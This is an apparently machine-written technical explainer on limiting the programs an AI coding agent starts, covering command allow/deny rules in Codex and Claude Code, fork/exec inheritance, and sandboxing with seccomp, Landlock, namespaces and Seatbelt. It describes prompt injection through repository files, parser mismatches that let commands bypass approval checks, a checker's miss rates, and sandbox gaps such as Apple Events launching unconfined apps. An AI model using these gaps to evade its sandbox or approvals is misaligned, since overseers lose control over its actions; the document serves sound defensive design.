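# Controlling the programs an AI agent starts: command checks, child processes and executable identity

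## What happens when an agent runs one command

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out. For example, when a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again. Much of this work goes through a shell, a program that reads a line of text such as `make test` and starts the programs named in it. Those programs can in turn start others. Anyone who wants to limit what an agent does on a machine can apply limits to the text the agent submits, to each program as it starts, or to the files and network connections the programs use.

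Operating systems have had to contain untrusted programs since people began to share computers, and many of today's mechanisms come from that work. Agents add a steady supply of new code that no person has read and that outsiders can influence.

### From the model's output to the kernel

A language model produces text and cannot start a program. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's hosted service, the model proposes a tool call and other software carries it out. A tool call is a structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. For a shell tool, the main input is a command. Anthropic's *Bash tool* documents a format in which the message contains an identifier, the tool name `bash` and an input such as `{"command": "ls *.py"}`.

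The program that receives the message, called the agent runtime, runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for local machines. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

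The top-level command is the command text or argument list that the agent submits. The runtime can inspect or refuse it before anything runs. Products then handle it differently. Anthropic's tool expects the developer's application to keep one bash shell process running, so a working directory or environment variable set by one command still applies to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discards environment variables between commands, but according to Anthropic it captures the aliases and functions in the user's shell start-up file and applies them to every command. An alias replaces one piece of command text with another, so even the first word of a command can mean different things on different machines. Codex's shell tool takes an array of arguments, a working directory and a timeout.

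The shell has no direct access to the disk, the network or other processes. It reaches them through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Only the kernel can start a program, so the shell needs a system call for that too.

### Fork, exec and inheritance

Linux and other Unix-like systems traditionally start a program in two steps. The first, fork, creates a new process. A process is a running instance of a program, with its own memory and a number that identifies it. According to Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the new process, called the child, is a near-exact duplicate of its parent. The child's memory starts with the same contents as the parent's, but its process number is different.

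The other step is exec, a system call that replaces a process's current program with another. A successful exec never returns to the old program, because the kernel overwrites that program's code, data and stack with the new one's (Linux man-pages, *execve(2)*). The process continues with the same number and the same parent. From here on, "program launch" means an exec, and a process can launch several programs in its lifetime.

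The caller gives exec the path of a program file, an argument list and an environment. The argument list is an array of strings. For a compiler, it might include the names of the files to compile. By convention, the first string is the name of the program file, but the caller can put something else there. The environment is a set of `key=value` strings. It commonly holds settings such as PATH, the list of directories that a shell searches to find the file for a bare name like `make`. It often holds passwords and access tokens as well.

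The file can be a text script instead of machine code. If its first line starts with `#!` and the path of an interpreter, the kernel starts that interpreter and gives it the script's path as an argument. An interpreter, such as a shell, Python or Node.js, is a program that runs code supplied as data. Running `run_tests.py` may therefore start python3, with the script as its input.

Much of a process's state survives both steps. *Quine* (Ke, 2026), a design that runs language-model agents as ordinary Unix processes, sorts process state by how long it lasts. Memory disappears at exec or exit. Environment variables pass to children as independent copies and normally survive exec. Files outlast the process, and other processes can see them if permissions allow.

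A command can inherit open file descriptors, which are numbers that a process uses to refer to files, network connections or other channels it has already opened. After a fork, the child has copies of its parent's descriptors, and each copy refers to the same open file and shares its current position. Descriptors also stay open across exec unless a program has marked them "close-on-exec", according to the page for POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, in Linux man-pages' *exec(3p)*. The kernel checks a file's permissions when a process opens it, so a descendant that inherits an open descriptor can use a file that it would have no permission to open itself. The runtime can prevent this by closing or marking every descriptor that the command does not need before the command starts.

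Environment variables need similar care. If the runtime has an access token in its environment and passes that environment on unchanged, every descendant process receives the token unless someone deliberately withholds it. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's hosted containers hold only placeholders, and a proxy outside the container inserts the real secrets into requests to approved destinations. Child processes can also inherit restrictions from their parents, and confining a whole group of processes relies on this.

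### The running example: `make test`

Suppose a code repository contains a makefile, a file of instructions for the build program make. The makefile defines a target called `test`, whose one-line recipe changes to the `tests` directory and runs a Python script there. The script runs git, the version-control program, to fetch up-to-date sample data from a server over HTTPS. When the agent submits `make test`, the runtime passes this text to a new bash process, and six program launches follow.

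| Launch | Program | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bash | The runtime's settings |
| 2 | make | The submitted text |
| 3 | sh | make's default for running recipes |
| 4 | python3 | The recipe in the makefile |
| 5 | git | The Python test script |
| 6 | git-remote-https | git's way of handling an HTTPS address |

The last program opens the network connection. The example counts each program once; a trace of a real run may contain more launches.

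The third launch happens because make runs recipes through a shell by default. According to the GNU make manual, make normally starts a new shell for each line of a recipe, using `/bin/sh` unless the makefile specifies another. Make might run a very simple recipe without a shell, according to the manual's *Recipe Execution*, but this recipe needs one because it joins two commands.

A command rule allows, blocks or requires approval for a top-level command based on its text or arguments. Here the text is two words long, and the rule checks only one of the six launches, the launch of make. The runtime had already selected bash. The other four launches depend on the makefile, the test script and the defaults of make and git, none of which appear in the submitted text. More careful parsing would not identify the server, because the text does not contain its name.

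The process tree consists of the process started for the top-level command and all its descendants. It can contain fewer processes than launches. In *Implicit exec's in Bash*, Yeager (2019) traced the system calls of `bash -c hostname` and found that bash started, then replaced itself with hostname without forking, so two launches took place in one process. In a longer command, `sleep 1 ; exec hostname`, bash forked a child for sleep and then replaced itself with hostname, for a total of three launches in two processes.

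This is an old optimisation. Many programs run commands through `sh -c`, often with one simple command in the string, and an extra fork each time would slow them down. David Korn, who wrote the KornShell, makes this point in a comment on *additional sh -c example that uses exec*, an entry in the Austin Group's tracker for the POSIX standard. If both bash and sh replace themselves in the `make test` example, the six launches happen in four processes. A monitor that records only process creation would then log the first process as bash and miss its change into make, so a monitor has to watch exec to follow the programs.

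### Why the gap matters for agents

A person who types `make test` also can't tell from the command alone which programs it will start, but usually knows the project and has some reason to trust its makefile. An agent may have written the makefile a minute earlier. In a short example in Anthropic's documentation, Claude installs a Python library, writes a script that fetches a joke from a web service, and runs `python fetch_joke.py`. The command names only the interpreter and the script Claude just wrote, which contains the network request.

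NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that agentic tools execute arbitrary code by design, because they have to run the code they write to see whether it works. It concludes that controls inside the application are insufficient. The application can inspect a tool call before it runs, but once that call starts a subprocess, the application cannot see or control what the subprocess does.

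The other difficulty is that strangers can influence the agent. Language models receive both instructions and data as text, and a model may follow an instruction in a document it was only supposed to read, which is called prompt injection. NVIDIA regards the indirect kind, in which an adversary plants text in material the agent will read, as the primary threat to these tools. The planted text can be in a repository, a pull request, a git history, a file of standing instructions for agents, or a reply from a server that supplies tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside services.

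An attacker who can change files in the repository may not need to influence the model. A pull request that alters the test script can change what `make test` does, while the agent still submits the command for a legitimate reason. Asking the user to approve each command is a poor safeguard here because the command the user sees hasn't changed. NVIDIA also warns that frequent requests wear people down until they approve without reading.

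Vendors put different weight on checks of the command text. OpenAI's *Local shell* tells developers to sandbox execution or add strict lists of allowed and denied commands, and it strongly recommends sandboxing. Anthropic calls its own sample list of allowed commands a tripwire for obvious mistakes and describes isolation in a container or virtual machine as the real control. NVIDIA expects operating system restrictions to make command-level blocks redundant, except as a second line of defence if the sandbox has a fault. Relying on a list alone, as OpenAI's wording allows, is defensible if nothing on the list can start another program or run supplied code. But a coding agent's list almost has to include make or python3, and what those programs run depends on files that the list does not cover.

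### Complete mediation

The standard for judging these controls dates from the early 1970s. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Earlier defences had mainly kept outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel considered a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run programs, and concluded that the defence had to be in whatever controls the execution of those programs. An agent influenced by injected text is in much the same position as that user.

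The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what the program may do. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* used the name "complete mediation" for the requirement that every access to every object be checked. Combined with Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof, this means that every access a program makes must go through a check that the program cannot alter.

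A command rule falls well short of this requirement because it runs once, before any access takes place. Anderson also wrote that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. By that reasoning, an organisation that relies on a rule allowing `make test` has made make, sh, python3, git, git-remote-https, the makefile and the test script part of its security apparatus. Few organisations could defend that choice, especially when the agent can edit the makefile and the test script.

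Saltzer and Schroeder also concluded from the principle that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They added that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed since. Clicking "always allow" for `make test` stores such a result. The approval stays in force after the makefile changes, even though it was based on what the makefile did before. NVIDIA likewise asks for fresh approval every time an action would break a sandbox's isolation rules.

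Saltzer and Schroeder saw a violation of their principles as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to examine the design more closely. They did not regard the principles as absolute rules, so a command rule can still be worth having if another control covers the launches and accesses it misses.

### What was asked for, what is running, and what it can reach

Much confusion about these controls comes from treating the answer to one of three questions as the answer to another: what the agent asked for, which program is running now, and what that program can reach. The evidence for each answer is in a different place.

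The runtime receives the top-level command before anything runs, so it has evidence of what was requested. Evidence of which program is running has to come from the kernel, which handles every launch. The argument list is weak evidence of this because the caller writes it. A process's access depends on file permissions, the descriptors and secrets it has inherited, and any limits that the operating system or a virtual machine places on the process tree.

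The answers can differ. In the `make test` example, the request may be proper and git-remote-https may be the genuine program from the operating system's supplier. But if someone has changed the server address in the test script, that program can contact an attacker's machine and still pass an accurate identity check. A limit on network destinations would block the connection regardless of which program made it. It would not protect the source files in the repository, which an unknown program in the process tree could still overwrite if the tree has permission to write there.

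## Writing command rules and knowing what they guarantee

Codex and Claude Code both let users write command rules, usually a line or two each, and both check the submitted command against those rules before anything runs. They differ in how they parse the command and, more importantly, in what they do with a command that a rule allows.

### How Codex applies a rule

A Codex rule has a pattern, a decision and an optional written justification, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, which describes the feature as experimental. The pattern is a list of words, and it matches a command whose argument list starts with those words. An element of the pattern can also be a set of alternatives. The decision is `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. A small rules file might look like this:

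```python
prefix_rule(pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]], decision = "allow")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "add"], decision = "allow")
prefix_rule(pattern = ["rm"], decision = "forbidden",
            justification = "Ask the user to delete files.")
```

Suppose the agent submits `gh pr view 7888`, which uses GitHub's command-line program to display a pull request. The argument list is `gh`, `pr`, `view`, `7888`. Its first three elements match the first pattern, which places no condition on the fourth, and no stricter rule matches, so Codex allows the command.

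An agent often wraps its commands in a call to a shell, such as `bash -lc "git add . && rm -rf build"`. The argument list then has only three elements, and the last one holds the whole chain. Codex recognises these wrappers for bash, zsh and sh. If the text inside consists only of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`, Codex splits it into separate commands, each with its own argument list. In this example, the rules allow the git command and forbid the rm command. Codex applies the strictest result, in the order forbidden, prompt, allow, so it refuses the whole chain.

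The refusal depends on the rule for `rm`. Without it, the `rm` command would match no rule, and OpenAI promises only that Codex would not allow the chain automatically. The outcome would then depend on Codex's sandbox and approval settings.

If the text contains a redirection, a variable, a wildcard, a command substitution or control flow such as a loop, Codex does not try to split it. It applies the rules to the whole invocation, with `bash` as the first word. The results for these examples are:

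| Submitted command | What Codex compares with the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `gh pr view 7888` | One list starting `gh`, `pr`, `view` | Allowed |
| `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` | One list with `--repo` in third place | No rule matches |
| `git add . && rm -rf build` | Two lists, one for git and one for rm | Refused |
| `gh pr view 7888 > pr.txt` | One list starting `bash`, `-lc` | No rule matches |

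Leaving complex scripts whole is cautious for allow rules, because a rule for `gh pr view` cannot approve a script that also does something else. But a rule that forbids `rm` will not catch an `rm` inside an unsplit script, because the rule matches commands that begin with `rm` and the script begins with `bash`. A separate rule that prompts the user for the bash wrapper should catch such scripts, though the user will see more prompts.

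### What "allow" permits in Codex

In Codex, an "allow" rule lets the agent run a command without asking and also runs it outside the sandbox, the set of limits that the operating system enforces on the agent's commands. Most people would expect only the first effect. "Allow" is also the default decision, so if someone writes a rule and forgets to state a decision, the command runs outside the sandbox.

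Such a command escapes the limits that Codex sets by default on a developer's machine. Those limits block network access and allow commands to write only in the active workspace, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. Some directories inside the workspace stay read-only, including `.git`, where git keeps the repository's history and settings.

A developer could easily end up with an allow rule for `make test`. The test script in the running example fetches sample data over HTTPS. That connection fails inside the default sandbox, so Codex has to ask for permission to run the command with network access. After answering the same question several times, the developer adds the command to the allow list.

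From then on, bash and make start outside the sandbox, and so do their descendants, including the shell that runs the recipe, python3, git and git-remote-https. They all run with the developer's ordinary permissions. The test script can read any file the developer can read, including private keys in the home directory. It can also write outside the workspace, and git-remote-https can connect to any server the machine can reach. The developer wanted to allow one download, but the rule removed the limits on both files and the network.

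The rule's pattern is a prefix, so it also matches `make test install`, which tells make to build both targets. Codex saves a rule added from its terminal interface in the user's configuration, at `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`, and loads that file in later sessions. The approval therefore also applies in other repositories on the machine, each with its own makefile.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of eight coding agents, found that a matching allow rule in Codex CLI 0.171.0 switched off the sandbox even when the user had started Codex in read-only mode. Without the allow rules, the read-only sandbox prevented every lasting file change in the 116 cases Li ran in it. The documentation describes what "allow" does, but a user who chose read-only mode could reasonably expect it to take precedence over allow rules.

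There is a case for letting some programs, such as `gh`, run outside the sandbox, because they need the network and the user's credentials to do anything useful. OpenAI (2026) gives two examples of rules that allow this from its own use of Codex. One covers viewing and listing pull requests, and the other inspecting resources in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The subcommands in these rules read information from a remote service and aren't meant to run code from the repository. `make test` is a poor candidate for such a rule because its purpose is to run that code.

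In the running example, it is better to keep the command in the sandbox and give it limited network access. Codex has a setting that turns on network access for sandboxed commands and a proxy that restricts that access to named domains. The domain restrictions also apply to subprocesses, so git-remote-https could reach only the server with the sample data. The limits on writing files would stay in force.

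### How Claude Code's rules differ

Anthropic documents a rule format that names a tool and, in parentheses, the text the rule applies to. `Bash(make test)` matches only that exact command. In `Bash(make test *)`, the `*` stands for any text, so the rule also matches the command with anything after it. The first rule lets a user approve `make test` without approving `make test install`, which a Codex prefix cannot do by itself.

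Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. As in Codex, a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad prohibition. If a deny rule covers every `aws` command, a rule that allows `aws s3 ls` has no effect.

Claude Code handles compound commands in more detail than Codex does. Every part of a chain must qualify before the chain can run without a prompt. Deny and ask rules also apply to commands inside loops, subshells and command substitutions, whereas Codex would not split a script containing these into separate commands. Claude Code does not assume that a command is harmless if it can parse only part of it, and prompts the user instead. It also always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters.

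Some programs, called wrappers, run other programs. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` runs the project's tests with a time limit. Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers before matching, so a rule for `npm test` also covers this command. It does not remove development environment runners such as `npx` and `docker exec`, and a rule that allows everything after `devbox run` allows any command. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command. For other wrappers, such as `watch`, and for uses of `find` that delete files or run commands, Claude Code does not accept a prefix rule as approval.

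When a user answers a prompt with "don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves the rule for the current repository only, so approving `make test` in one project does not approve it in others. For a compound command, it saves a rule for each part that needed approval. To guard against repositories that bring their own permissions, Claude Code ignores allow rules in a project's settings file until the user accepts a trust dialog for the folder, and Codex loads project rules only from trusted projects.

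An allow rule in Claude Code lets a command run without asking the user. It does not by itself take the command out of the sandbox, which is a separate layer with its own settings. But the user has to enable the sandbox, and if it is off, an allowed `make test` runs with the user's ordinary permissions, as it does in Codex.

Anthropic's deny rules match the form of a command that Claude usually writes. They do not match the same program under another path or inside `sh -c`, and Anthropic states in its documentation that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules that try to restrict arguments are also fragile. For example, a rule meant to limit the download program curl to one website depends on where the address appears in the command, and it cannot control redirects from the server. Users who need a firm limit on files or network access should use the sandbox, which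 also covers child processes.

### Why a matching rule may not control the result

In all eight agents in Li's study, the runtime parses the command text, decides whether to allow it, and then passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. Because shell syntax is complicated, the two parsers may split the text into commands differently, and the runtime can then approve something other than what the shell runs. Li traced one such fault, found in two of the agents, to an external parsing library, so users could not have prevented it by writing their rules carefully.

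The remedy is to execute the same interpretation that the check approved. Li's prototype, ShellPlan, does this. It accepts only a strict subset of bash, translates the text once into a structured plan, and checks every command in the plan. It then launches the approved programs directly with exec, without a shell. It sends anything outside the subset to the user. In Li's own tests, ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases and sent 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands to the user, while Codex's checker sent 37 under a matched policy.

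The strictness can prevent agents from completing ordinary work. Six leading models completed all 36 standard development runs with ShellPlan in place, but across ten models and a wider set of tasks, completion fell from 93 of 100 runs without a guard to 74 with ShellPlan. Most of the drop was among smaller models. ShellPlan also rejected all 108 read-only steps in one set of recorded agent sessions because the agent had started each command with `cd`, which the prototype does not support.

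Even a correctly parsed command can do something unexpected if its environment has changed. With a different PATH, `make` may run a different file. Other variables can point a program to a different configuration file or make it call a helper program. In a shell that stays open between commands, an earlier command may have made such a change, and the text of the next command won't show it.

Claude Code treats variable assignments at the start of a command differently in allow and deny rules. An allow rule still matches only if the variables are on a known-safe list, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, while a deny rule still matches whatever variables are assigned. Claude Code also prompts the user before running a command that sets PATH, even when the rest of the line is read-only. These checks don't cover variables that were already set when the agent started. To control those, the runtime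 can build a fresh environment for each command from a short list of variables, with PATH limited to directories that the agent cannot write to. ShellPlan does not do this, and its guarantees assume that the inherited environment is trustworthy.

Configuration files in a repository can have the same effect. Git can automatically run scripts called hooks at certain points in its work, and a repository's settings can name other programs for it to call. Claude Code therefore prompts the user when a command changes to another directory and then runs git there, even if each half would be harmless alone. ShellPlan reads the repository's git settings before each git command and continues only if every setting is on an approved list.

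Other programs start programs or write files as part of their normal job. Some tools that people think of as read-only have options for doing so, and Li found that all eight checkers approved some commands that used them. ShellPlan addresses this by listing the options and number of arguments each program may take, and sending everything else to the user. This works for about 20 common utilities whose arguments describe what they will do.

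A rule that allows make, npm or the Python test runner pytest cannot guarantee what the command will affect, because the code these programs run is in the project's files. Li leaves all three outside ShellPlan's formal guarantee of a command's effects. Li also replayed commands from recorded sessions in which agents had worked on real software bugs, using a policy that allowed pytest but not changes to the workspace. Of the 398 commands that ShellPlan admitted, 44 had effects outside the policy, all of them pytest runs. These were ordinary test runs, not attacks, but a rule that allows pytest by name would also admit a run that does something worse.

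Another difficulty with rules that block commands is that their author has to think of every command that could do the unwanted thing. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, examined 1,709 lists of blocked commands from public repositories and found that 69.0% to 98.6% of the relevant lists, depending on the file operation, missed at least one equivalent command. Adding rules to close the gaps is hardly practical, since on a standard Debian Linux system a list meant to stop the agent reading certain files would need 217 more commands on average. The operating system could cover all of these commands by enforcing one limit on the files themselves.

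Li counted 171 security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass approval of shell commands. Of these, 58 affect ten mainstream coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI, and the other 113 affect OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Vendors can fix a parser or add a missing case, and users should install those updates.

### How far a better checker can go

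Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *CARE* specifically for shell commands and measured its false alarms as well as its detections, so it is a good test of what command checking can achieve. *CARE* places a checker between the agent and the shell. The checker receives one command at a time, with enough information about the file system to work out which paths the command refers to, but it does not receive the user's request or the conversation.

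CARE processes each command in three stages. The first, canonicalisation, puts the command into a standard form by removing shell wrappers, normalising quotation marks and decoding some kinds of disguised text, without running anything.

The attribution stage then scores the command from 0 to 1 in four ways. The semantic score depends on the program's name, its important options and their context. The path score depends on the sensitivity of the files involved and whether the command reads or writes them. A pattern score comes from 139 rules for known dangerous idioms, most of them based on public catalogues of attack techniques, and a structural score comes from the syntax. CARE combines the four as follows:

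score = 0.3 × semantic + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. Anything in between gets a warning and goes to the resolution stage. There, CARE denies the command immediately if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as a write to a protected path. Otherwise it sends the command to a language model with instructions to deny if in doubt. In one worked example, a command runs its real work in a new bash process. It has a semantic score of 0.60 and zero for everything else, which gives an overall score of 0.18. The language model classifies the command as an attempt to leave something behind on the machine, and CARE denies it.

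The main test used 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. The dangerous ones came mostly from two public collections of attack tests, and the safe ones mostly from a public collection of everyday shell commands. Liu and colleagues count 12 baselines, but two are versions of CARE and one is having no guard, which leaves nine competing guards. The table gives the results for CARE and three of its competitors.

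| Guard | Dangerous commands detected | Safe commands blocked | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |
| CARE without the language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer (fixed rules) | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| LLMJudge (a language model reviews every command) | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian (IBM's safety model) | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |

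Only Granite Guardian detected more, and it blocked nearly half of the safe commands. CARE also barely interfered with ordinary work. On 300 harmless tasks, it blocked one command, and a model solved 57.00% of the tasks with CARE and 57.33% without a guard.

CARE did less well on commands that differed from those in the main test. On three further test sets it blocked between 8% and 13% of the safe commands, around ten times the rate in the main test. Liu and colleagues also had a language model write 600 attack commands and ran them in an isolated container. The attacks succeeded 74.83% of the time with no guard, 52.50% with CARE, and 37.33% with the version of CARE that doesn't use a language model. The same model wrote the attacks and judged borderline commands, which may explain why it approved some commands that the fixed rules had already flagged. A team mainly worried about attacks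 should therefore prefer the version without the language model and accept more false alarms.

The main results also look different when dangerous commands are rare. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, then in 10,000 commands CARE would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of the commands it blocked would be harmless. Someone determined to get a dangerous command through could also keep trying.

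CARE stops checking once the shell receives the command. Liu and colleagues exclude attacks spread over several commands, such as downloading a file in one step and running it in another, and they say the checker only partly reduces risk and still needs a sandbox. In the running example, CARE scores the words `make test` and any paths in them, but it does not read the makefile or the test script. When Liu and colleagues removed each kind of evidence in turn, removing the semantic score reduced performance the most. CARE therefore relies heavily on recognising what a named program usually does, which is a poor guide to what make will do.

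### Using rules for mistakes, records and questions

Command rules are more dependable against mistakes than against attacks. An agent that is about to delete a directory or push unfinished work to a shared server by mistake will probably write the command in its usual form, and a rule for that form will stop it. The rule's justification can also help the agent recover, since Codex may include it in the refusal. For rules that forbid a command, OpenAI advises naming an alternative in the justification, such as a different search program.

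Rules also record what an organisation meant to permit. A Codex rule can include examples of commands that should and should not match. Codex checks these when it loads the file, so a badly written pattern fails before anyone relies on it. `codex execpolicy check` shows which rules apply to a command and their strictest decision. Codex can also export logs of approval decisions and tool results. OpenAI uses these logs alongside ordinary security alerts, because an alert shows that a process started or a file changed, while the agent's logs show what the user asked for.

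A third use of command rules is to decide when the agent must stop and ask a person. The number of questions matters as much as their content. Chen and Lin cite a figure from Anthropic that users accept 93% of approval requests, and they interpret it as approval fatigue, an effect of frequent requests that NVIDIA also warns about. The figure alone does not prove this, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Even so, each unnecessary question probably makes users less careful with the necessary ones.

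Both vendors now let users hand some approval decisions to a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Codex has an optional reviewer that looks for signs of data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. According to OpenAI, it can approve low-risk and medium-risk requests where policy allows, requires clear user authorisation for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. If the review itself fails, the action does not run. The reviewer handles only actions that already need approval, so a command with an allow rule in Codex runs outside the sandbox without being checked by the reviewer or the user.

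The `make test` project should therefore have few allow rules and only a handful of prompts. Codex's standard preset runs commands inside the workspace without asking, and Claude Code by default runs sandboxed commands without asking once the user has enabled its sandbox. With these settings, neither product needs a rule that allows `make test`. A prompt for `git push` is worth having in both, because pushes are infrequent and affect other people. The prompt will catch a push that the agent submits as a command. If the test script runs the push, the submitted command is still `make test`, so the prompt doesn't appear and only a limit on the process tree can stop the push.

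## Confining the whole process tree

Confinement limits the files, network connections and system calls available to the first process, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits on every process descended from it. This means nobody has to predict what a makefile or test script will launch. If a test script runs `git push`, for example, the command has to connect to a server, and the kernel can apply the limits to that connection whichever program opens it.

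### Why the limits reach every descendant

The argument that confinement covers a whole process tree is a short proof by induction, with four premises:

- The launcher applies the limits to the first process before that process runs any untrusted code.
- A child created by fork starts with a copy of its parent's limits.
- A process keeps its limits when it launches another program with exec.
- No process inside the boundary can remove or loosen its limits.

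The tree starts as one process, and the limits apply to it. Every later change is a system call. A fork adds a child with the same limits, an exec leaves the limits in place, and no other call can loosen them. The limits therefore cover every process in the tree, at any depth and after any number of launches.

A limit can satisfy most of these premises and still be useless. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes an early OpenAI prototype that tried to block the network with environment variables. The variables sent web traffic to a dead address, and a directory of stub programs took the place of the real SSH tools. Child processes inherit these settings, but any process can ignore the variables or open a connection directly, so the last premise fails. Wiesen calls the protection "only advisory", and OpenAI later built a stronger version.

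The proof covers only processes in the tree. A program outside the tree, such as a container daemon, may act on requests from a confined process. An unconfined program may later run a file that a confined process wrote.

### no_new_privs and seccomp

Exec needs special care on Linux because it can add privileges. If a program file is marked setuid, a process that executes it runs as the file's owner, often root, the administrator account. Other files give the process capabilities, which are separate parts of root's privileges.

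A process can set a bit called no_new_privs, which prevents exec from giving it or its descendants the power to do anything they could not have done without the exec call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, fork, clone and exec all preserve the bit, and no process can clear it.

The no_new_privs bit does not limit access to files or the network, and it does not affect privileges that a process already holds. A suitably privileged process can still change its user identity, so the launcher should drop privileges as well as set the bit. The bit may also prevent a kernel security module from tightening a process's restrictions at exec, which can interfere with policies that give each program its own limits.

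Seccomp filters system calls. It checks each call's number and arguments and can refuse the call. It can stop a process from creating network sockets, but it cannot tell one file path or server name from another because it cannot read text that an argument points to in memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation, filters persist across exec, and an unprivileged process must set no_new_privs before installing one. Otherwise a user could start a setuid program under a filter that made it misbehave. A process can add filters, but the kernel has no call for removing them.

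### Landlock

Landlock lets an ordinary process restrict its own access to files and ports. A ruleset lists the kinds of action it handles, such as writing files, and the kernel denies those actions unless a rule allows them. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, documents that every child inherits the restrictions and that a process can only add to them, so they stay in force on all descendants. Each new ruleset adds a layer, up to a limit of 16, and every layer must permit an access.

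Landlock's file restrictions do not apply to files the process opened before the restrictions took effect, so the launcher has to close any descriptor the command should not have. By default, the restrictions cover only the calling thread and its later children. Other threads in the same program keep their old access unless the launcher uses a flag that restricts them all, and older kernels do not support that flag.

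Landlock cannot currently restrict chmod and chown, which change a file's permissions and owner, or stat, which reads a file's metadata. A script without write access to the home directory could still change the permissions on the user's files there. Mounting the directory read-only would prevent that. Landlock's network rules specify ports, not servers, so a rule that allows port 443 for HTTPS allows connections to any server on that port.

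Landlock's coverage also depends on the kernel. Before version 3 of its interface, Landlock could not deny truncation, so a process without permission to write to a file could still empty it. Version 4 added control over TCP connections, and version 10 added control over UDP. The Linux kernel documentation for release 7.2 includes the UDP rules.

Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program checks the kernel's version and applies whatever restrictions are available. This is sensible for an application meant to protect its users on any machine. It is less suitable for a launcher of untrusted code, because the same configuration gives a weaker boundary on an older kernel. A launcher should specify the minimum version it needs and refuse to start on anything older.

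### Namespaces

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of a system resource. A process in a new network namespace has no outside network connection unless someone sets one up. In a new mount namespace, some directories can be read-only or missing. A child process starts in its parent's namespaces unless the parent asks for new ones, and calling exec does not change which namespaces a process is in.

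An unprivileged process can create a user namespace, which gives it every capability inside that namespace, and then use those capabilities to create other kinds of namespace. The no_new_privs bit does not prevent this because no exec is involved. But the process cannot escape to the host's network this way, because joining an existing namespace requires capabilities that apply in that namespace, and its new ones do not.

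These new capabilities let the process call parts of the kernel that an ordinary process cannot reach, and a bug there might let it escape confinement. A seccomp filter can refuse the creation of user namespaces, and Landlock gained a rule for the same purpose in version 12. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict user namespaces by default. Anthropic notes that this also stops bubblewrap, which Claude Code uses to set up its Linux sandbox, until an administrator adds a security profile for it.

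### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt, the sandbox framework built into macOS, runs a command under a profile of rules that can limit access to files, network connections and some communication between programs. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* states that all child processes of Claude Code's commands inherit the same boundary, whether Seatbelt or bubblewrap enforces it. NVIDIA also describes Seatbelt as covering every process in the sandbox, however it starts. These statements support the conclusion that every descendant process stays confined, but they do not separately address whether the restrictions survive fork, whether they survive exec, and whether a process can remove them. They are weaker evidence than the kernel documentation provides for Linux.

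By default, Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events, which one Mac application uses to control another. If a user allows them, a sandboxed command can use them to make macOS launch another application, which then runs outside the sandbox.

### The order in which a launcher applies the limits

OpenShell is NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes, and it confines the agent itself as well as the agent's commands. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives the order in which its Linux version sets up the boundary:

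1. The driver for the container system or virtual machine prepares an outer boundary and an identity that is not root.
2. The sandbox runtime checks its identity, the absence of capabilities, the no_new_privs bit and the kernel features it needs.
3. It installs a first seccomp filter and creates a launcher process, whose children inherit filters on network calls.
4. A trusted supervisor verifies the boundary and gives permission to launch.
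5. The new child process turns off core dumps, which are copies of a process's memory saved after a crash.
6. The child applies the Landlock restrictions.
7. The child installs its last seccomp filters and uses exec to start the agent.

Much of this order is necessary because some steps block actions that other steps need. The filter in step 3 blocks mounting, so the driver has to set up the file systems beforehand. The filters in step 7 prevent the process from installing any more filters, so they come last. Untrusted code starts only with the final exec, when all the limits are in place.

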